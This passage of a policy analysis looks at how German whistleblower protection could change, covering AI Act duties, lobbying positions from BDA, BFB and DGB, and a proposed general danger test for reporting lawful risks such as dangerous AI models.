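The plans could still affect whistleblowers indirectly, because each abolished duty removes a breach that people can safely report, unless the same conduct violates another law. For example, if a company no longer has to send a document to an authority, an employee is no longer protected for reporting that the document is missing or false. Germany cannot change the duties in the AI Act, but the EU's Digital Omnibus had a similar effect when it postponed the high-risk rules. A general danger test would make whistleblower protection less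 dependent on such changes.

Business associations mostly want a lighter law. In *Hinweisgeberschutz mit Augenmaß nachjustieren* (2023), the employers' confederation BDA opposed fines for companies without an internal reporting office. It argued that these companies are already at a disadvantage because their staff can report only to an authority. The Act contains such fines nevertheless. In *Bürokratieabbau* (2025), BDA called more generally for thresholds that exempt small and medium-sized companies from bureaucratic duties.

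The federation of liberal professions (BFB), which represents groups such as doctors, lawyers and architects, goes much further. Its *Evaluierung Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* (2024), a lobby register entry still current in June 2026, calls for an evaluation of how often people use the new channels. If the result is not positive, the BFB wants the Bundestag to amend the Act, let it expire or raise its threshold, for example to 500 employees. Letting the Act expire or raising the threshold would violate the Directive, so the BFB would first have to persuade the EU to change it. Frequency of use is also a questionable test, because a channel that receives one report in five years may still prevent a serious accident.

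The trade unions have concentrated on workers' rights. The DGB's 2022 proposal to cover all rules that protect employees would protect someone who reports discrimination, but not an engineer who warns that a model is dangerous even though it breaks no rule.

The European Commission's evaluation of the Directive could lead to a longer list of reportable breaches. A general danger test, which would also protect reports of lawful dangers, would be a larger step because the Directive was designed to help authorities enforce EU law. Germany could introduce such a test without waiting for the Commission.
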